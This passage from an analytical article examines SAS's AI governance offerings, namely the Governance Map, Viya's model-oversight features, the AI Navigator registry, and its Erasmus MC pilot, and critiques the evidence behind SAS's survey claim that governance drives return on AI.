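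Customer confidentiality is a good reason not to publish the details of a refused sale, but a weaker reason not to publish totals. Without naming anybody, SAS could report how many proposals the committee reviewed in a year, how many it asked staff to change and how many the leadership rejected. Townsend told Techzine that when AI companies at least say they are doing the right thing, he can hold them to account. Outsiders would need figures like these to hold SAS to account.

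### The same four parts for customers

SAS also offers the QUAD's four parts to other organisations. In 2025 it launched the AI Governance Map, which starts with an online questionnaire. SAS says the customer then receives a report on how mature its governance is in oversight, compliance, operations and culture, as well as a comparison with others in its industry and a plan for what to do next. The recommendations draw on more than 700 possible actions, according to SAS's *AI governance*.

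Within SAS, the operations part of the framework is largely about developing products, but for a customer it is about how work gets done and whether the organisation's data and processes are ready for AI. Townsend gave CIO&Leader an example from SAS itself, which had just invested heavily in overhauling its financial system and so had to think carefully about whether to add AI to it. Oversight for a customer means deciding who is accountable, who monitors AI decisions and how fast to let change happen.

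SAS AI Governance Advisory, the team behind the map, gives customers free advice, beginning with a short meeting. It helps them decide what governance should mean in their organisation and adapt tools to their needs. Townsend says many now want help setting up their own oversight committees. His advice on where to begin has become more modest. In 2025 he urged companies to "start bold" and suggested a moonshot against cancer. On The Bridgecast in 2026 he said, "Don't go try to solve for cancer", and recommended starting with repetitive, laborious tasks.

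The free service also helps SAS find buyers. SAS tells people who fill in the questionnaire that it may use their answers to follow up with them, and if the assessment finds gaps, SAS can offer to sell them software that fills those gaps. The industry comparison could also mislead customers. If Townsend is right that hardly any organisation has put responsible AI fully into practice, a bank could score above its peers and still have weak governance.

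## Governance tools in SAS products

SAS sells two main kinds of software for governing AI. SAS Viya, its platform for data, analytics and AI, contains tools for examining models and the data behind them. SAS AI Navigator is a newer online service that tracks where an organisation uses AI and which rules apply. SAS says customers can connect the two or use Navigator without Viya.

### What Viya's governance features do

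BigDATAwire described most of Viya's governance features in 2023, and SAS also lists data masking as a capability of its software. The table's last column matches each feature to the principle it serves most directly.

| Feature | What it does | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model repository | Keeps models built in SAS, Python or R in one place, so that staff can monitor them in the same way | Accountability |
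| Model card | Summarises a model's accuracy, fairness, explainability and drift for technical and non-technical readers | Transparency |
| Bias assessment | Compares a model's results for different groups of people | Human-centricity, which includes equity |
| Explanation of results | Estimates which inputs most affected a result | Transparency |
| Drift monitoring | Tracks whether a model's behaviour or accuracy is changing | Robustness |
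| Data lineage | Records where data came from and what happened to them on the way | Transparency |
| Data masking | Hides values that could identify a person | Privacy and security |

Many data scientists use the free programming languages Python and R instead of SAS's own. Without a shared repository, a bank might monitor its SAS models closely and forget one that an analyst wrote in Python. Townsend justifies the repository by arguing that everyone in an organisation needs to understand a model's decay and its explanations in the same way.

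Drift can make a model inaccurate even if nobody changes it. Suppose a credit model correctly predicts that 4 in 100 borrowers will default in its first year. Interest rates then rise, and 7 in 100 default while the model still predicts 4. Defaults take months to appear, so a bank should also watch for changes in the applications, such as a sudden rise in applicants' debts.

The features can interfere with each other. For example, masking applicants' race makes it harder to check a model for racial bias. The software supports inclusivity the least. A bias assessment may show that a model works badly for some group, but it can't bring that group's experience into the design.

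### A worked bias check

In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. It approves 600 from group A (60%) and 420 from group B (42%). Demographic parity, a common measure of bias, compares the two approval rates. The gap is 18 percentage points, and the ratio is 42 divided by 60, or 0.70. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 in hiring as a sign of possible discrimination. The bank would flag the model if it used the same threshold. The bank could raise the ratio to 0.80 by approving 60 more people from group B or 75 fewer from group A, though the second option would hurt people in group A and help nobody.

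The ratio also doesn't account for who would have repaid. Suppose everyone the bank approved would have. If 700 applicants in group A and 490 in group B would have repaid in total, the bank approved 86% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. If 700 in each group would have repaid, it approved 86% of the creditworthy applicants in group A but only 60% in group B. The ratio is 0.70 in both cases, although the second is much more worrying.

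Even in the first case, group B's lower repayment rate might come from past discrimination in jobs or housing. The bank would have to decide whether to do anything about that, for example by offering smaller loans that more people could repay.

### How SAS AI Navigator works

SAS announced Navigator in April 2026 at SAS Innovate, its annual conference. The product was then in private preview (SiliconANGLE, *SAS expands agentic AI and governance capabilities with broad platform updates*, 2026), and SAS expected to release it in the third quarter. In July, Townsend told Scouting for Growth that his team was still working towards a minimum viable product. SAS launched Navigator on 5 October (Bannier, *SAS tames AI chaos*, 2026), five days after the quarter ended.

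SAS's own example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions and runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model, or on Microsoft Copilot. A company would probably govern a Claude chatbot in six steps:

1. It registers the chatbot as a use case and describes what it is for, such as answering questions about bills.
2. It links the use case to Claude. If the company also uses Claude to summarise meetings, that is a separate use case with a link to the same model.
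3. It names an owner, perhaps the head of customer service.
4. It attaches the policies that apply, which might include a relevant law and the company's own rule that a person must handle complaints.
5. It adds evidence, such as test results and approvals. Navigator keeps an audit trail and sends an alert if documents are missing.
6. When the company withdraws the chatbot, it records the retirement.

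For Copilot, only the linked product would change. The links help when something goes wrong with a model, because the company can see which of its services depend on that model and whom to call.

Companies using Navigator don't have to write all the policies themselves, because Protiviti, a consulting firm, and Asenion, an AI governance company, supply "policy packs" for it. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance* that these contain compliance guidelines, risk classifications and sets of questions. For example, a pack could include a question for the chatbot's owner about whether customers know they are talking to a machine. The owner would still have to answer honestly, and someone would have to check the answer.

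### Recording a system and restraining it

Navigator mainly records and documents AI systems. Suppose a company's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the company doesn't offer. Navigator can show which policy the chatbot broke, who owns the chatbot and whether anyone tested it for this mistake. To prevent the promise, the company would need a technical restraint, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. If the chatbot could also issue refunds, the company could remove its access to the payment system.

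SAS's product page, written before the launch, makes this distinction less clear. SAS says Navigator "enforces governance workflows" and supports bias detection and the evaluation of a model's output. But the features it lists are mostly registries, alerts, documents and reports, and it says Viya provides the "technical foundation" for developing models and overseeing their risks. A workflow can require approval before a chatbot goes live, but that will only stop an unapproved release if the company prevents staff from bypassing the workflow.

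The same is true of shadow AI, the tools that employees use without approval. Navigator can show employees which tools the company has approved or prohibited, but listing a tool as prohibited doesn't block access to it. SAS's page doesn't describe how Navigator would discover a tool that nobody has registered. Kristi Boyd, a trustworthy AI specialist at SAS, told the German technology publication heise, "You can't govern what you don't see." Employees who paste customer records into an unapproved chatbot have a reason not to register it.

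Harald Weiss wrote in the heise article that Navigator addresses the "smallest common denominator" of internal visibility, rules and approvals. He called this unspectacular but sensible, since a company has to know what AI it uses before it can apply the rules of each country and industry. He added that interpreting those rules takes legal and industry knowledge that a generic platform can't supply. SAS says that using Navigator doesn't guarantee compliance with the law.

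This is still useful because many organisations would struggle to list all their AI systems, let alone the people responsible for them. But executives may mistake a complete record for proof that a system is safe.

### The early test at Erasmus MC

Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam and the largest in the Netherlands, tested Navigator before its release. Lagonsin quotes Michel van Genderen, an intensive care doctor there, who sees "real potential" for Navigator to become a valuable tool for documenting and governing AI in a health care organisation. He also called it "a promising foundation" for bringing governance together in one place, and said its structure and intent match what the hospital believes policy oversight needs.

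Van Genderen was mostly talking about what Navigator could become. He didn't say that it had found an unsafe system, saved staff time or improved anyone's care, or that the hospital would keep using it. Erasmus MC is also a SAS partner. The two set up the Responsible Ethical AI in Health Care Lab with Delft University of Technology, and the lab tries to turn ethical principles into technology for clinical use. This partnership gives the hospital relevant expertise but makes the test less independent. A more informative account would include how many AI systems the hospital registered and how many of those its managers hadn't known about.

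### Governing the use case

Navigator follows Townsend's view that organisations should govern use cases, because the same model can be far riskier in one job than in another. On Scouting for Growth, he extended his comparison of AI to electricity, saying that engineers at the power company worry about transformers, but the people in a studio care whether the lights are on.

The host asked Townsend what he would tell a chief executive who claims to have governance handled because the company audits all its models. Townsend answered, "show me your work". He considers audits necessary but insufficient. He would also ask where AI is causing harm and where it is producing value, starting with an inventory.

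Townsend is right that a company can't determine whether its refund chatbot is safe by auditing Claude alone, but some risks come from the model itself. If a supplier's update makes a model more likely to invent facts, every use case that depends on it may get worse on the same day. Navigator links models to use cases, so it handles this risk better than Townsend's electricity comparison suggests.

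Governing by use case also creates more work. A company with five models might have 200 use cases, each needing an owner, policies and evidence. The company would have to reserve the closest scrutiny for the riskiest ones, or owners would soon start copying answers from one form to the next.

### Making responsible conduct easy

Townsend's second design idea, a response to that burden, is to make responsible conduct "irresistible", a word he admits is partly poetic licence. He reasons that most people don't want to break laws or hurt anyone, but they are busy and will do whatever is easiest. Teams often encounter governance after they have finished building something, when it can only get in the way. *SAS Launches AI Governance Tools to Tame Agentic AI in the Enterprise* (Robb, 2026) quotes him as saying that governance "has to be convenient".

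He therefore told his team to make Navigator attractive and intuitive, and to question how much detail it needed. The home page shows the question "How are we doing?" with a smiling or frowning face as the answer. Townsend wants to spend five minutes or less there, and would close the program if the face is smiling and he has no tasks. He said the product should help people exercise good judgement and that engagement is not the goal.

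This is a good approach to the paperwork. An owner is more likely to complete a short form than a long one, and an incomplete inventory isn't much use. Working out whom a chatbot might fail is harder to speed up. The owner may need to talk to customers who are deaf or speak little English, which will take much longer than five minutes.

The smiling face could itself encourage the automation bias that Townsend warned about in 2023. Navigator can only assess what it has on record. If a department hides its riskiest tool, Navigator may still show a smiling face, giving an executive with five minutes to spare little reason to look further. Townsend accepts that an organisation needs the will to govern as well as the software.

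### Does governance drive growth?

When SAS announced Navigator, Townsend called AI governance a "growth driver" that lets people push the limits of AI in a structured and secure environment. SAS's main evidence is *The New Economics of Trust*, the 2026 edition of its annual study with IDC, a market research firm. The researchers surveyed 2,699 decision-makers in 28 countries, focusing on banking, insurance, life sciences and the public sector, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Trustworthy AI practices drive high ROI and business success*.

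SAS (2026) explains in its German announcement that the study rated each organisation in five areas:

- data quality and governance
- model governance and control
- explainability and fairness
- policies for responsible AI
- auditability and accountability

IDC called organisations that scored at least 80 out of 100 "leaders" and those that scored below 40 "laggards". Among leaders, 62% reported a strong or high return on their AI projects, compared with 4% of laggards. This comparison is the source of SAS's claim that organisations with trustworthy AI practices are 15 times as likely to report strong returns.

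Gibson (2026), in *Trustworthy practices boost companies’ ROI in AI*, reported that the survey also found trust to be lower for AI agents (66%) than for generative AI (76%), and that 97.2% of users override AI recommendations in at least some cases. The most common reason was that the AI could not explain its decision. SAS treats overrides as a cost, and some of them surely are. But an override that catches a mistake is useful human oversight, and the 97.2% includes anyone who overrides even one recommendation in a thousand.

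Governance could plausibly increase returns through explanations, since employees may get more out of a system they understand. Clear rules could also save them from waiting for permission. But the 15-fold figure is a poor guide to the size of these benefits.

The ratio of about 15 compares the two ends of the scale and leaves out every organisation that scored from 40 to 79. It also depends heavily on the small share of laggards with strong returns. If that share were 6% instead of 4%, the ratio would fall to about 10. By another measure in the same study, organisations with the strongest practices had gains 1.85 times as great across 13 business outcomes. In 2025, SAS said that organisations prioritising trustworthy AI were 60% more likely to double their return on AI projects. The benefit of governance almost certainly didn't grow that much in a year, and the two editions probably compared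 different groups and outcomes.

The returns are also self-reported. A manager who is proud of the company's AI programme may rate both its governance and its profits generously, which would produce a link between the two even if neither rating were accurate.

Governance may help companies succeed with AI, but success may also lead them to invest in governance. A company that makes money from AI can afford auditors and specialists, and has more to lose from a scandal. SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), the previous edition, found that organisations invest more in responsible AI as their use of AI matures. In the 2026 study, 85% of leaders were increasing their investment in trustworthy practices by more than 10%. SAS presents this as leaders widening their advantage, but they could also be spending the proceeds of earlier success.

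Good data could also explain part of the link. Models usually work better with accurate, complete data, and data quality counts towards the trustworthiness score. SAS reports that organisations with optimised data foundations are four times as likely to see strong returns. A company could therefore improve its score and its profits by cleaning up its customer records, without giving anyone more power to question a harmful project.

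Regional results also complicate the claim. In Oceania, the trustworthiness score rose by 3.3 points to 59.5 between 2025 and 2026, while the business impact score fell by 13 points. Geekzone's *AI market continues to mature in APAC, SAS report shows* (2026) notes that better governance alone is unlikely to produce the next gains there, partly because the region lacks computing infrastructure. In the 2025 edition, Turkey scored higher than Ireland on trustworthiness (3.76 against 3.26 out of 5) but lower on impact (3.3 against 4.06). Governance could still help in all these places, since other factors might hide its effect.

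SAS has a commercial interest in the result. It commissioned the 2025 edition and cited the 15-fold figure when it launched Navigator. Kathy Lange, one of the IDC analysts featured in the 2025 report, also endorsed Navigator's centralised approach at the launch. This is a reason to want evidence from researchers with no ties to SAS, though it doesn't make the survey figures false.

A better study would follow the same organisations for several years and compare their audited returns before and after they improved their governance. SAS could start with Navigator's customers and publish how many previously unknown AI systems they found, how many projects they changed or stopped as a result, and how many customers stayed once they had to pay after the first six months, which are free.
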